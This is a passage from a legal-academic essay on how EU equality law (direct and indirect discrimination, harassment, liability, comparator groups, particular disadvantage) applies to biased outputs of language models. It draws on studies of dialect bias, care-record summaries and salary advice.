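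Kondapally and Smerdon found stronger bias when a model compared two texts than when it judged each alone. This helps explain why the German scores are so high. When a model must give one of two writers the better job, a slight bias can lead it to make the same choice nearly every time.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, found much smaller effects when they presented texts singly. They put 260 sentences, each in four varieties of English, into prompts about prospective tenants, neighbours and roommates, and measured how probable ten open-weight models made adjectives such as "shady" or "reliable". The measure was

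q = log P(adjective | dialect) − log P(adjective | standard American English)

with an adjustment for word length. For Nigerian Pidgin, the average q for negative adjectives in tenant screening was 0.181, which makes such a word about 20 per cent more probable, since e^0.181 is about 1.2. Across all three settings, negative adjectives became more probable after African American English and Nigerian Pidgin, and less probable after Nigerian Standard English, than after standard American English. The effects were only modestly larger than those of swapping "likes red" for "likes blue". For Nigerian Pidgin, "loud" and "quiet" rose together, which looks more like confusion than a stereotype. The clearest result was that "foreign" became more than twice as probable for prospective neighbours who wrote in Pidgin. A language model had written the Nigerian sentences and two native speakers had checked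 them, so they may differ from what Nigerians actually write.

So the size of the bias seems to depend heavily on how a company uses the model. The results are likely to be closer to the German ones when a recruiter has it choose between applicants than when a recruiter has it describe each applicant separately.

Whether dialect bias concerns a protected ground depends on whose dialect it is. In *CHEZ*, the Court described ethnic groups as marked in particular by a common nationality, religion, language, culture and background, so language is relevant. But in *Jyske Finans* (2017), a case about a Danish lender that asked borrowers born outside Europe's free-trade area for extra identification, it held that a single criterion such as country of birth cannot establish ethnic origin. Speakers of Bavarian would probably fail to qualify as an ethnic group. In 2010 the Stuttgart labour court dismissed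 the claim of a woman whose application was returned marked with a minus sign and "Ossi", slang for an East German, because the court did not consider East Germans an ethnic group. North Frisians have a better argument, since Germany recognises the Frisians as a national minority. The study by Bui and colleagues includes both dialects, and bias with the same score could be lawful against speakers of one and unlawful against speakers of the other.

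Writing in Pidgin is strongly connected with ethnic origin for a Nigerian in Dublin or Turin. She could argue, following *Dekker*, that a penalty on Pidgin falls almost entirely on people of West African origin, and that it does not matter that Nigerians who write standard English escape it. A company would reply that its system reacts to a way of writing that people can change. European courts usually treat language requirements as neutral criteria, and a court would probably do the same here. She would then be claiming indirect discrimination, so she would not have to prove a near-complete overlap between Pidgin and ethnic origin, but the company would be allowed to justify its practice.

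### Harassment

An insult that leads to no decision fits neither direct nor indirect discrimination well, but may be harassment. A claimant has to establish unwanted conduct, a link to a protected ground, a violation of dignity, and a hostile or degrading environment. The directives let member states define harassment according to national law and practice, so the threshold varies.

Suppose a customer with a Roma surname asks a telephone company's chatbot about her bill, and it replies that Roma never pay. The remark concerns ethnic origin, is degrading regardless of intent, and is unwanted. A tester who spends an hour prompting a chatbot to produce an insult would find it harder to argue that the insult was unwanted.

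The hostile environment is the difficult element. According to Hacker and colleagues, it normally takes several hostile acts to create one. They discuss a 2009 ruling by Germany's Federal Labour Court on racist graffiti that an employer had left on the wall of a workplace toilet. The court found no hostile environment because the graffiti affected only a very small part of the workplace. Hacker and colleagues regard a chatbot as different because the conversation is the service itself. That argument is persuasive for a customer who depends on the chatbot, but less so for one who reads a single offensive line and closes the window.

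Harassment is easier to establish with a tool that staff must use all day. If one answer in a thousand contains an insult, a customer who receives ten answers a year has about a one per cent chance of seeing one that year. An employee who receives 20 answers on each of 220 working days will see four or five a year on average, as will her colleagues, and she cannot avoid the tool. She can also rely on all six protected grounds. An employer who knows about the insults and keeps the tool running is in a worse position than one who has just discovered them.

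A person can be a victim of harassment even if the remark describes someone else. In *Coleman* (2008), the Court held that the ban on harassment also protected an employee whose child was disabled. Hacker and colleagues infer that when Google's photo software labelled black people as gorillas, other black users could have complained if the effect on them was serious enough.

A harassment claim fits openly degrading text better than an indirect discrimination claim does. The claimant needs no comparator and does not have to show that she lost a job or a service, and the respondent can hardly justify the insult. A harassment claim would not help Emre, whose summary was polite but incomplete. Hacker and colleagues doubt that a milder stereotype, such as that men are more boring than women, would reach the threshold for harassment.

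### Deployer, provider or user

The directives prohibit discrimination but do not specify who is liable. National laws mostly place liability on whoever makes the decision or supplies the service. Kelly-Lyth therefore considers the employer the obvious respondent when software affects a hiring decision. An employer who deducted five points on a paper form from everyone who had attended a girls' school would be liable whatever the person adding up the points was thinking, and she sees no reason to treat software differently. It should make no difference whether the employer built, bought or rented the system.

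Users are liable when they are themselves employers, landlords or traders. A landlord who posts a generated advertisement seeking "a young German couple" has published it as his own. A recruiter who pastes applications into a private chatbot account still acts for the company. Under Section 109 of Britain's Equality Act, an employer is liable for what staff do in the course of their work, even if it did not know, unless it took all reasonable steps to prevent the conduct. This defence gives employers a reason to have clear rules on unofficial chatbot use. Kelly-Lyth's approach would deny the defence to a company that had introduced the system itself. The directives do not cover private people writing at home.

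Hacker and colleagues accept that the deployer is normally liable under current law, but argue that the provider should be liable too. Under joint and several liability, the victim could sue either for the full amount, and whoever paid could recover a share from the other according to their contract or degree of fault. Providers profit from the system, and the cause of the discrimination often lies in their training data or the feedback they used.

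Technical research supports the view that the provider and the deployer both contribute to the result. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six language models tended to continue text in that dialect with standard English. Adjusting the models' internal activity while they ran changed this more than instructions in the prompt did. A company that rents a model over the internet can usually change only the prompt, so the more effective remedy is usually available only to the provider. But the deployer decides whether the model compares applicants side by side, which Kondapally and Smerdon found to increase the bias.

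The difficulty is that a provider neither employs Emre nor rejects him. US law has partly addressed this. In April 2024 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination, supported an applicant's claim against Workday, which sells hiring software. A federal judge let the claim proceed that July on the theory that Workday might have acted as the employers' agent. But Workday built its product for hiring, while a company that offers a general model may not know that anyone uses it for applications. Once it has released the model's weights for download, it has no way of finding out. Making it fully liable for every use would also weaken the deployer's incentive to test the system on the actual task.

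Other EU rules do little to close the gap. The European Commission withdrew its proposal for an AI liability directive in 2025. A new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but according to its preamble, discrimination by itself does not create liability under it.

A 2013 judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice on Google's search suggestions offers a more limited model. The court held that Google had to act once it knew that a suggestion violated someone's rights. Google had, for example, suggested the word "prostitute" to people searching for Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president. Hacker and colleagues see a parallel with language models, although the ruling concerned personality rights, not equality law. A similar duty would let Emre, or an equality body acting on his behalf, send the provider evidence of the eight-point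 gap and hold it liable if it did nothing. But it would give him no claim against the provider for the interview he had already lost.

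## Comparator groups: who is compared with whom

Emre has a practice to challenge and a company to sue, but he must still show that the practice had a worse effect on him, or on people like him, than on a comparator. His claim can fail if the court chooses a different comparator from the one he proposes.

### How courts choose the comparator

A direct discrimination claim can rest on a comparison with one other person. Under the Race Equality Directive, the comparison is with how another person "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation". The comparator may therefore be a colleague, a predecessor in the same job, or an imaginary person (a "hypothetical comparator") who differs from the claimant only in the protected characteristic.

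A court deciding an indirect discrimination claim compares groups, so it needs to define the pool, meaning the people it counts. Wachter and colleagues draw the main principle from *Allonby* (2004), in which the Court of Justice used the contested rule to decide who belongs in the pool. Debra Allonby taught part-time at an English college, which ended her contract and took her back through an agency. As a result, she lost access to the teachers' pension scheme, which admitted only people with a contract of employment. The Court held that she could rely on figures about teachers who met every condition of the scheme except that one.

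Emre's pool is the 600 people whose applications the model summarised. If the job requires a forklift licence, the company may ask the court to count only applicants who hold one. If 120 of the 200 applicants of foreign origin and 320 of the other 400 do, and the recruiter invited only licence holders, the invitation rates become 20 and 25 per cent, and the gap shrinks from eight points to five. A court would probably accept this smaller pool, since nobody disputes the licence requirement. But the company could not leave out applicants whose German is unpolished, because polished German is the condition Emre is challenging.

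*Allonby* also limits the comparison to people whose treatment has a single source, meaning one body that is responsible for the inequality and could correct it. Allonby could not compare her pay with that of a man the college still employed directly, because the agency set hers. Similarly, Emre cannot compare himself with applicants to a rival company that uses the same model. If a court let him sue the provider, however, the provider might be the single source for all its customers, and the pool could become enormous. Wachter and colleagues see the same problem with online platforms, whose reach is arguably global.

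For a public chatbot, the choice of pool could decide the case. A woman who complains about career advice would count only the users who asked for such advice. The company might prefer to count all its users, including the millions who asked for recipes, where men and women got equally good answers. *Allonby* supports the woman's choice, because the practice she challenges does not affect people who asked for recipes.

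### Ethnic groups: *Jyske Finans* and the Danish housing case

Even an apparently perfect comparator does not help if the court doubts that the difference concerns a protected ground. An example is the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Jyske Finans* (2017). Ismar Huskic, a Danish citizen born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, bought a used car with his Danish-born partner, partly on credit. The dealer emailed the lender both driving licences, which showed their places of birth but not their nationality. The lender asked Huskic for a copy of his passport or residence permit and asked his partner for nothing further.

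The Danish Equal Treatment Board awarded the borrower compensation for indirect discrimination. A district court upheld the award but thought the discrimination was direct. The Court of Justice found neither kind of discrimination, because the Danish bodies had relied only on country of birth, and a state may have several ethnic groups. It rejected the argument that the lender's practice favoured people of Danish ethnicity, and required "a specific concrete comparison" instead of a general, abstract one. In *Maniero* (2018), it took the same approach to a scholarship for people who had passed Germany's first state law examination. Nothing showed that this requirement affected one ethnic group more than others.

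Some lawyers read these judgments as protecting only groups with a single ethnic origin. On that reading, the logistics company could defeat Emre's claim by pointing out that its 200 applicants of foreign origin came from Turkey, Syria, Poland and a dozen other countries.

The Court rejected that reading on 18 December 2025, in the case about Danish public family housing. Danish law requires landlords to reduce such housing in poor districts where "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have made up more than half the residents for five years. Landlords in similarly poor districts with a smaller proportion of these residents do not have to. The comparators were therefore the residents of those other districts, who had similar social problems but did not face the same risk of losing their leases. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly case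 law digest* (2026), an indirectly discriminatory rule need not disadvantage people of one particular ethnic origin. The Court left the Danish court to decide whether the law discriminated.

In *Race, Housing, and the Limits of EU Anti-Discrimination Law*, De Vries and Ganty (2026) welcome this correction but point out that the Court still requires a combination of factors to establish ethnic origin, as it did in *Jyske Finans*. They object that people discriminate on the basis of one feature, such as a surname, when it marks someone as foreign.

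Their objection matters for language models, because a name is often the only sign of origin in a prompt. Emre's lawyers could reply that a Turkish name, unlike a birthplace on a driving licence, suggests a language, a family background and often a religion all at once, and that these are the factors the Court lists. That argument would probably succeed, but the Court has not decided the point.

### Combined grounds: *Parris*

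A model may treat women well on average and people of Turkish origin well on average, but treat women of Turkish origin badly. Scholars call this intersectional discrimination. The leading EU case is *Parris* (C-443/15, 2016). David Parris, a lecturer at Trinity College Dublin, wanted his partner of 30 years to receive a survivor's pension. His pension scheme paid one only if the member had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. Ireland did not recognise civil partnerships until 2011, when Parris was 64, so gay men of his age could not meet the condition.

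The Court found no discrimination based on sexual orientation or age. It then held that a rule that does not discriminate on either ground alone cannot do so through their combined effect. Wachter and colleagues note that the judgment has drawn criticism for this reason, and that national laws on multiple discrimination have produced little case law.

To see what the ruling means for a text generator, imagine that summaries of job applications mention the applicant's leadership experience at these rates:

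| Applicants | German name | Turkish name |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 60% | 60% |
| Women | 60% | 40% |

If the four groups are equally large, women average 50 per cent and men 60, while applicants with Turkish names average 50 per cent and those with German names 60. Each comparison on a single ground shows a gap of ten points, although women with Turkish names are twenty points behind each of the other groups. A court might consider ten points too little on either ground and, following *Parris*, could not add the two gaps together.

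The claimant can partly avoid this by comparing women with Turkish names only with women who have German names. Ethnic origin is then the only difference, and the comparison shows the full twenty points. The Court accepted a claim about a subgroup of one sex in *Roca Álvarez* (2010), so this approach has some chance of success. The Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 goes further and expressly recognises discrimination on a combination of sex and another protected ground, but only in matters of pay.

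### The person addressed, the person described and the group portrayed

When a chatbot addresses a user, the comparator is another user who asks for the same thing. Anna can compare herself with Thomas. If she cannot find a real user like Thomas, the directive lets her rely on how the chatbot would have answered one. For an indirect discrimination claim, the comparison pool is everyone who asks the chatbot for career advice.

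The person described in a text may never have used the model. Emre neither wrote the prompt nor read the summary, but his comparators are easy to identify because the company had the model summarise 599 other applications for the same job. The same is true of patients, tenants and benefit claimants whose files an office summarises, who are in a comparable situation because the office will use every summary for the same decision.

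When a text portrays a group without mentioning any real person, there is no comparator. In the parent's bedtime story, the male surgeon cannot serve as the comparator for the female nurse, because characters in a story have no rights under the directives. Comparing readers does not work either, because mothers and fathers who send the same request get the same kind of story. One could compare the proportion of female nurses in the stories with the proportion in hospitals, but the directives require a comparison with other persons, not with a number.

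No rejected applicant had come forward in *Feryn*, but the director's statement still divided possible applicants for the firm's jobs into immigrants and everyone else. The Danish housing case is similar. The Court's press release, *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), explains that offensive classifications in a law may themselves amount to less favourable treatment. The official label applied to particular districts, whose residents could compare themselves with people in equally poor districts that did not have it. The nurse in the bedtime story does not refer to any real person, so the story does not identify people to compare in this way.

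A comparator becomes available when the text is about a particular person. If two parents each ask for a story about their own child, and the model makes Lena a nurse and Max a surgeon, Lena's parent can compare her story with Max's. The parent would still have to show that a story can disadvantage Lena.

### Paired prompts as an artificial comparator

A judge who needs a hypothetical comparator normally has to guess, for example, how a letting agent would have treated a caller with a German surname on the same afternoon. Equality bodies sometimes use situation testing, in which two testers contact the agent with matching stories, but Wachter and colleagues note that its admissibility is contested. The testers also differ in voice and manner, and the agent may remember the first call.

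With a language model, a tester can use paired prompts to replace the guess with an experiment. The tester sends Anna's and Thomas's messages in separate conversations, so that the first cannot influence the second, and keeps the model, system prompt and settings the same.

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, bases this kind of test on counterfactual fairness, a definition by Kusner and colleagues. A system is fair to a person if its output would be the same in a world where only that person's protected characteristic differed. Applied strictly to a language model, this would require the entire output distribution to be identical for Anna and Thomas. Testers usually measure something simpler. They give each text a score s and calculate

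D = average of s over the texts for group A − average of s over the texts for group B

with many draws from the model for each group. The score can be 1 if an answer recommends a management post and 0 if it does not. With Thomas as A and Anna as B, D is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15, the fifteen-point gap from the earlier example. For a summary, the score might be the number of health problems it mentions.

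A D of zero does not prove equal treatment. If experts rate the thoroughness of answers out of ten, and Thomas's answers always score five while Anna's score zero half the time and ten the other half, both average five. Differences can also cancel out across prompts, for example if a chatbot favours men who ask about engineering and women who ask about nursing. Every score also leaves out some features of the text, so a test that counts recommendations would miss a condescending tone.

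### Objections to paired prompts

A common objection is that a name can suggest more than sex or origin. In Germany, Thomas was a fashionable name for boys in the 1960s, while Anna was much more common for girls born around 2000 than for those born in the 1960s. If a model has picked up this pattern, a test using these two names may in effect compare a man of 60 with a woman of 25, and advice that Anna should gain more experience could reflect her apparent age. Names can also suggest class or region. Testers can reduce the problem by using many matched pairs of names, such as Thomas with Sabine and Lukas with Anna, or by stating the age in the message. If the gap persists across matched pairs, age is unlikely to explain it. If the gap disappears, Anna may have an age discrimination claim instead, since the directives cover age in vocational guidance.

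Class makes the comparison more difficult. Suppose that a model disfavours Turkish names only because it associates them with poorer families, and treats German names associated with poverty just as badly. The company could then argue that it has not discriminated directly on ethnic grounds, even though a Turkish name still lowers an applicant's chances. An indirect claim would remain open if the penalty falls mostly on people of Turkish origin.

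Another objection is that changing a person's sex may change the facts. If a tester turns a woman with a history of mastectomy into a man, the new text describes a very unusual patient, and a good summary should treat the two patients differently. Testers can exclude such records, but the results then do not cover the cases in which sex matters most. In other cases, doctors may properly advise a woman and a man with the same complaint differently, so a medical expert would have to say which differences are appropriate. A similar problem arose in pregnancy cases, and in *Dekker* the Court found sex discrimination without a male comparator. That solution helps where a model penalises something only women experience, but it does not help a tester decide what a fair summary of a mastectomy would be.

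The most serious objection to paired-prompt tests is that real users do not send identical messages. Suppose a careers chatbot ignores names and recommends management posts in 60 per cent of its answers to confident messages and 40 per cent of its answers to tentative ones. If 30 per cent of men and 60 per cent of women write tentatively, men get the recommendation in 54 per cent of cases and women in 48 per cent. A test that changes only the name would find no difference, because it holds constant the writing style that causes the gap.

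Paired prompts can also overstate the gap. If the fifteen-point gap arises only when users sign their names, and one in five does so, the gap across all users is about three points. Paired prompts therefore suit a direct claim better than an indirect one. An indirect claim is about the people the practice affects, so the tester needs real messages from men and women, or at least a realistic sample. For hiring summaries, the company already has such a sample in the applications it received.

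### The London care-record study

Rickman, of the London School of Economics, applied the paired method to real case notes. Social workers write a short description of each older person whose care needs they assess, and language models can summarise these notes for staff who have no time to read the whole file. Rickman asked whether the summary changes when only the person's sex is changed in the notes.

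The notes came from a London local authority and dated from 2010 to 2020. They covered 3,046 older people, 2,030 of whom had a portrait of at least 200 words. Rickman removed duplicates, texts over 500 words, and notes that would not describe a comparable situation if the person's sex were changed, such as those mentioning domestic violence or sex-specific body parts. Meta's Llama 3 then corrected the spelling in the remaining notes and wrote a second version of each with the sex changed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Rickman dropped pairs whose sentences did not match in number and length. This left 617 pairs, 361 originally about women and 256 about men. The average age was 82.5.

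Four models summarised both versions of every note. Two were small open models from 2024, Google's Gemma (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion). The other two, Google's T5 and Meta's BART, were from 2019 and served as benchmarks. Each model was run at six maximum-length settings, producing 29,616 summaries in all.

Rickman compared the summaries in three ways. Two programs, Regard and SiEBERT, scored how positive each sentence was. Rickman had rejected a third program because it gave different scores to the original male and female notes, which were identical except for sex. Rickman also used word lists to measure how often the summaries dealt with physical health, mental health, physical appearance and subjective judgements. Finally, Rickman tested whether individual words appeared more often for one sex, correcting for the large number of tests.

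Llama 3 showed no significant difference between the sexes on sentiment, themes or individual words. Gemma showed differences on all three. These are the numbers of theme words in the two models' summaries:

| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
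| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

For Gemma, the first three differences were statistically significant. With 3,702 summaries per sex, the physical-health figures average about 3.9 words per summary for women and 4.1 for men, so D is roughly −0.2. This difference is small, and the individual words are more revealing. Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women, and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. It used "text" 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men, because it more often began a woman's summary by describing the document instead of the person.

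Some pairs of summaries differ in ways that a care manager would notice. One summary said that a man went into hospital after a fall and was treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the female version called these "subsequent health complications". Another described an 84-year-old man living alone with a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, while the female version of the same notes was summarised as a woman who was independent "despite her limitations". The models had left details out of the women's summaries, not invented them for the men. Rickman checked 54 medical terms across all the summaries and found only 18 cases of a model adding a diagnosis that was not in the notes.

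The older models gave mixed results. BART used more subjective language for men, but described women as making "unwise" decisions 12 times and men 5 times. That difference was not statistically significant, but Rickman observes that a single such sentence could influence a care professional. Tests on about 400 artificial case notes again found differences in Gemma's summaries and none in Llama 3's.

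### What a court could infer from the study

If a council had used this version of Gemma for its care notes, the study would be good evidence that a person's sex influenced the summaries. The paired notes contained the same illnesses and needs, so the council could not attribute the difference to women being healthier. As with Anna's name, the evidence points to direct discrimination.

The study does not show that any woman received less care, because Rickman measured texts and nobody made decisions based on them. A care manager may also have met the person or read the full file. The study also does not show how Gemma summarises job applications, or how newer versions and larger models behave. It covers only 617 of the 3,046 people, all with fairly short notes, and does not test changes of ethnic origin.

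A council could use the Llama 3 result as evidence that it chose the model carefully, but not as proof that its summaries treat men and women alike. Rickman found no significant difference in word counts and sentiment, but accepts that the methods could miss differences in tone or framing. Llama 3 also prepared the notes that it later summarised, which may have improved its result. Rickman also cites research on summaries of Wikipedia content that found more gender bias in Llama 3 than this study did.

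Where the woman lives would matter too. Britain's Equality Act covers sex discrimination by public authorities, but the EU directives on sex equality may not cover free municipal care or the town hall's chatbot.

A court would also have to decide which sex was disadvantaged. Both sentiment programs rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive than those of men. More positive text would normally help the person described in a job reference, but a care manager who reads that Mrs Smith is coping well may give her fewer hours of help.

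## Particular disadvantage: when a difference in text is a legal harm

A paired test can show that a model describes Mr Smith and Mrs Smith differently. To claim indirect discrimination, Mrs Smith must also show a particular disadvantage, meaning that the practice leaves people of her sex worse off than others. The courts worked out what this requires in cases about funerals, dismissals, electricity meters and a civil service exam.

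### A risk is enough

In 1988 an Irishman living in London buried his son in Tipperary. The British authorities refused to help with the costs because they paid only for funerals held in the United Kingdom. The dispute ended with the Social Security Commissioner's decision *CIS 51/90* (1997), and the father received £900. The decision quotes the Court of Justice's reasoning in *O'Flynn* (C-237/94, 1996) that, unless a government can justify it, a rule is indirectly discriminatory if by its nature it is likely to affect migrants more than nationals, so that they risk ending up worse off. Nobody had to count the migrant workers who had lost the payment.

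*O'Flynn* concerned the free movement of workers, but the words "would put" in the equality directives express the same idea. This reasoning suits rules whose effect anyone can predict, as in *O'Flynn*, where immigrants were obviously more likely than other people to bury relatives abroad. A court could reason in the same way about the logistics company's system prompt, since people who write German as a second language are less likely to sound polished. It could not do so for a careers chatbot whose prompt asks only for short, realistic answers, because nothing in that prompt suggests that women will get worse advice. Somebody has to measure the answers.

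In *Essop and others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)* (2017), a dispute over a civil service promotion test, the UK Supreme Court held that a claimant who has measured a gap does not have to explain it. Ethnic minority candidates had passed at 40.3 per cent of the white candidates' rate, and the likelihood of this happening by chance was one in a thousand. Lady Hale, who gave the judgment, used the example of an employer who requires a high chess grade. This would put women at a disadvantage because their average grades are lower, even though there is no generally accepted explanation for the difference. She added that the reason for a disadvantage need not be unlawful or under the employer's control. On that reasoning, a company cannot answer a claim just by pointing out that its chatbot's bias comes from training data it has never seen.

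### No fixed threshold

Nicole Seymour-Smith lost her job after 15 months, when British law protected employees against unfair dismissal only after two years. In 1985, when the government introduced that condition, 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women met it. In *Regina v Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Nicole Seymour-Smith* (1999), the European Court of Justice told national courts to check whether a "considerably smaller percentage" of women than men could comply, and said the 1985 figures did not appear to show this. But it added that a smaller gap could also be evidence of discrimination if it persisted and stayed relatively constant over a long period.

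English judges had already disagreed about the same rule. The High Court thought the statistics did not prove a disproportionate effect, but the Court of Appeal found indirect discrimination. In 2000 a majority of the House of Lords accepted that the gap had lasted long enough to count, but held that the government's aim of encouraging recruitment justified the rule.

EU law has no numerical threshold for a particular disadvantage. The Court has instead used phrases such as "far more", "considerably more" and "almost exclusively women", which Wachter and colleagues collected. When the Court has relied on percentages, it has often used the proportion of women among the people a rule affected. It found 80 per cent sufficient in one case and about 87 per cent in two others. An Advocate General, who advises the Court, thought 60 per cent would probably be too little. In the United States, the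 Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has a rule of thumb that a selection rate below four-fifths of the majority group's rate is initial evidence of an adverse impact (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*).

A smaller gap can be enough when it concerns pay. The UK Supreme Court decided *Essop* together with a case about prison chaplains whose pay rose with length of service. Muslim chaplains earned £31,847 a year on average and Christian chaplains £33,811, because the Prison Service had employed Muslim chaplains on salaries only since 2002. The court accepted this difference of less than six per cent as a particular disadvantage.

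Courts must also check that the statistics cover enough people and do not reflect a "purely fortuitous or short-term" effect. This condition could help a company whose chatbot favoured men for six weeks, until the provider released a new version. If successive versions favour men by a similar margin, even a modest gap begins to look like the persistent disparity the Court described.

### Minor harms and stigma

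In *CHEZ* (C-83/14, 2015), a Bulgarian court asked the EU Court of Justice whether "particular" disadvantage meant a serious and obvious one. The Court of Justice held that no special degree of seriousness is necessary (judgment published by the Justice Initiative, 2018). "Particular" refers to the people affected, so the question is whether a practice disadvantages people of a given ethnic origin more than others. The Court of Justice also ruled out a condition in Bulgarian law that the treatment must harm somebody's rights or legitimate interests.

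Both rulings help people who complain about generated text. Nobody has a right to have a chatbot recommend a management post, so a company could have defeated such a complaint under the Bulgarian condition. Wachter and colleagues conclude that the number of people affected matters more than the severity of the harm to each, so a minor harm to many people can be enough. This reasoning fits text generators, which may give slightly worse answers to millions of people. The text must still make some difference to people's position. A court would be unlikely to find that a chatbot had put women at a disadvantage merely by using more exclamation marks when writing to them.

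In *CHEZ*, the Court counted two harms to the residents as part of the disadvantage. They could hardly read their meters, while meters in other districts were placed below two metres. The practice was also offensive and stigmatising, because the company had treated a whole district as potential electricity thieves for nearly a quarter of a century.

A bank's chatbot could do something similar by adding a fraud warning whenever a customer writes in unidiomatic German. The customer still gets an answer and loses only a few seconds, but also learns that the bank sees them as a possible fraudster. It is uncertain whether stigma alone would count as a particular disadvantage, because the residents in *CHEZ* also suffered a practical loss.

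*CHEZ* also widened the group of people who can complain. The shopkeeper was not Roma, but she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours, and the Court held that the directive protected her too. A German-born applicant with a plain writing style could likewise challenge the logistics company's prompt alongside Emre. In *Bervidi* (C-38/24, 2025), the Court applied similar reasoning to disability. It held that the ban on indirect discrimination covered an Italian employee who was not disabled but needed fixed hours to care for her severely disabled son. A careers chatbot that steers users away from supervisory jobs when they mention caring for a disabled child could therefore disadvantage the parents in the legal sense.

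The Danish housing judgment (C-417/23) is closer to *O'Flynn*, because the residents' disadvantage was a higher risk of losing their leases, not an actual eviction.

### Summaries that lower a ranking

Emre's missed interview is a disadvantage on any definition. Research on résumé screening suggests that recruiters often act on a model's output. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with a simulated AI that had racial preferences. The participants followed its recommendations up to 90 per cent of the time, even when its bias was moderate.

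It is harder to assess a claim when somebody has measured the summaries but not the decisions, as in Rickman's study of care notes. A large gap in the text can become a small gap in the outcome. In the invented figures used earlier to explain combined grounds, the summaries mention leadership experience for 60 per cent of women with German names and 40 per cent of women with Turkish names. Suppose the recruiter invites 25 per cent of applicants whose summary mentions leadership and 10 per cent of the rest. The invitation rates are then

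German names: 0.60 × 25% + 0.40 × 10% = 19%

Turkish names: 0.40 × 25% + 0.60 × 10% = 16%

The gap has shrunk from twenty points to three. If the recruiter reads every full application and ignores the summaries, it disappears.

The employer would ask the court to look at the invitations, and the claimant would prefer the summaries. For hiring, the employer has the better argument, because applicants want the interview and most never see the summary. But *O'Flynn* means that the claimant need not wait for a completed recruitment round. If the summaries leave out relevant experience more often for one group and recruiters rely on them, the practice is liable to deprive that group of interviews. A three-point gap would also affect many people in a large recruitment drive, since 300 out of 10,000 applicants with Turkish names would miss an interview.

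### Advice that lowers a request

When a chatbot advises a user, the user decides what to do with the text. The best-known evidence on such advice concerns salaries. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) used three experiments to test whether models treat people differently according to sex, ethnicity and migrant status. The results depended heavily on the task.

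In the first, the researchers told each model to play a person, such as a woman or a refugee, and answer multiple-choice questions from a standard knowledge test, using 1,800 questions on 18 subjects. Of 720 comparisons between pairs of personas, only five differed significantly, and two after they corrected for the number of tests. The differences showed no clear pattern.

In the second experiment, the user stated their sex, answered one of the questions and asked whether the answer was correct. Wherever the sexes differed significantly, the model accepted women's answers more often, including wrong ones. It is not obvious which sex this harms, because women get more approval, but a student who is told that her wrong answer is right learns less than one whom the model corrects.

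In the third experiment, a user applying for a junior or senior specialist post in Denver, in one of five fields, asked what salary to request. Each model answered each version of the question 30 times. The researchers compared men with women, four ethnic groups with each other, and expatriates, migrants and refugees with each other. They found significant differences in 111 of 400 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about 20 at the five per cent level. The models often suggested substantially lower salaries for women than for men, and for Black and Hispanic applicants than for others. They tended to suggest higher salaries for expatriates than for refugees. When the researchers combined the characteristics that drew the highest and lowest suggestions, the "male Asian expatriate" received significantly higher figures than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 cases.

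A court would need to know the size of each gap as well as its statistical significance. Suppose a model almost always suggests $95,000 to men and $94,000 to women. Thirty answers for each sex would be enough to show a highly significant difference, but the difference would be only about one per cent. The court would also have to consider each protected ground separately. Being a refugee is not a protected ground, although it may overlap with ethnic origin, and after *Parris* a claimant could not rely on the combined effect of several grounds.

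The most striking figures come from outside these experiments. TNW's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model advised a female applicant to request $280,000 a year and a male applicant with an otherwise identical prompt to request $400,000. But o3 is not one of the paper's five models, and the example is a single pair of answers. The experiments are better evidence, though they used 2024 models and a prompt that allowed only a dollar amount as an answer. Few users begin by stating their sex and ethnicity, but Sorokovikova and colleagues reply that assistants with a memory may already have this information from earlier conversations.

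A lower salary suggestion is probably a disadvantage in the legal sense. A company could argue that a modest request makes a job offer more likely, but that does not explain why only women should receive this advice. The loss is still uncertain, because the applicant may ask for more than the chatbot suggests, and the employer may offer a fixed salary whatever she asks for.

The text leads to a loss much more directly when the employer is the one asking. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024), by Geiger and colleagues, compared four OpenAI models' answers to prompts written as an employee and as an employer. In three of the models, the median recommendations for the two sides differed by $20,000 or more. If an employer asks what to offer Anna and then offers it, the generated figure becomes her pay. A gap as large as the one the prison chaplains faced would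 then be a difference in salary, and Anna would not have to prove that she would have negotiated well.

### An invented example: the careers chatbot

Suppose a public careers service's chatbot suggests technical training to 42 per cent of users who present as men and 30 per cent of users who present as women. The table shows these invented figures beside the real ones from *Seymour-Smith*.

| | Two-year employment rule | Invented chatbot |
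|---|---|---|
| Men who meet the condition or get the suggestion | 77.4% | 42% |
| Women who meet the condition or get the suggestion | 68.9% | 30% |
| Gap | 8.5 points | 12 points |
| Women's rate divided by men's | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Women's rate of missing out divided by men's | 1.38 | 1.21 |

Measured by success rates, the chatbot is clearly worse than the British dismissal rule. The gap between men and women is wider, and women get the suggestion only 71 per cent as often as men. An American regulator applying the four-fifths rule would investigate the chatbot because that figure is below 80 per cent, but the dismissal rule would have passed.

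The last row reverses the order. Women are only 21 per cent more likely than men to get no suggestion of technical training, because most users of either sex get none, whereas women were 38 per cent more likely to be without protection under the dismissal rule. If equal numbers of men and women use the chatbot, women also make up only 55 per cent of those who get no such suggestion, below the 60 per cent that the Advocate General thought too low.

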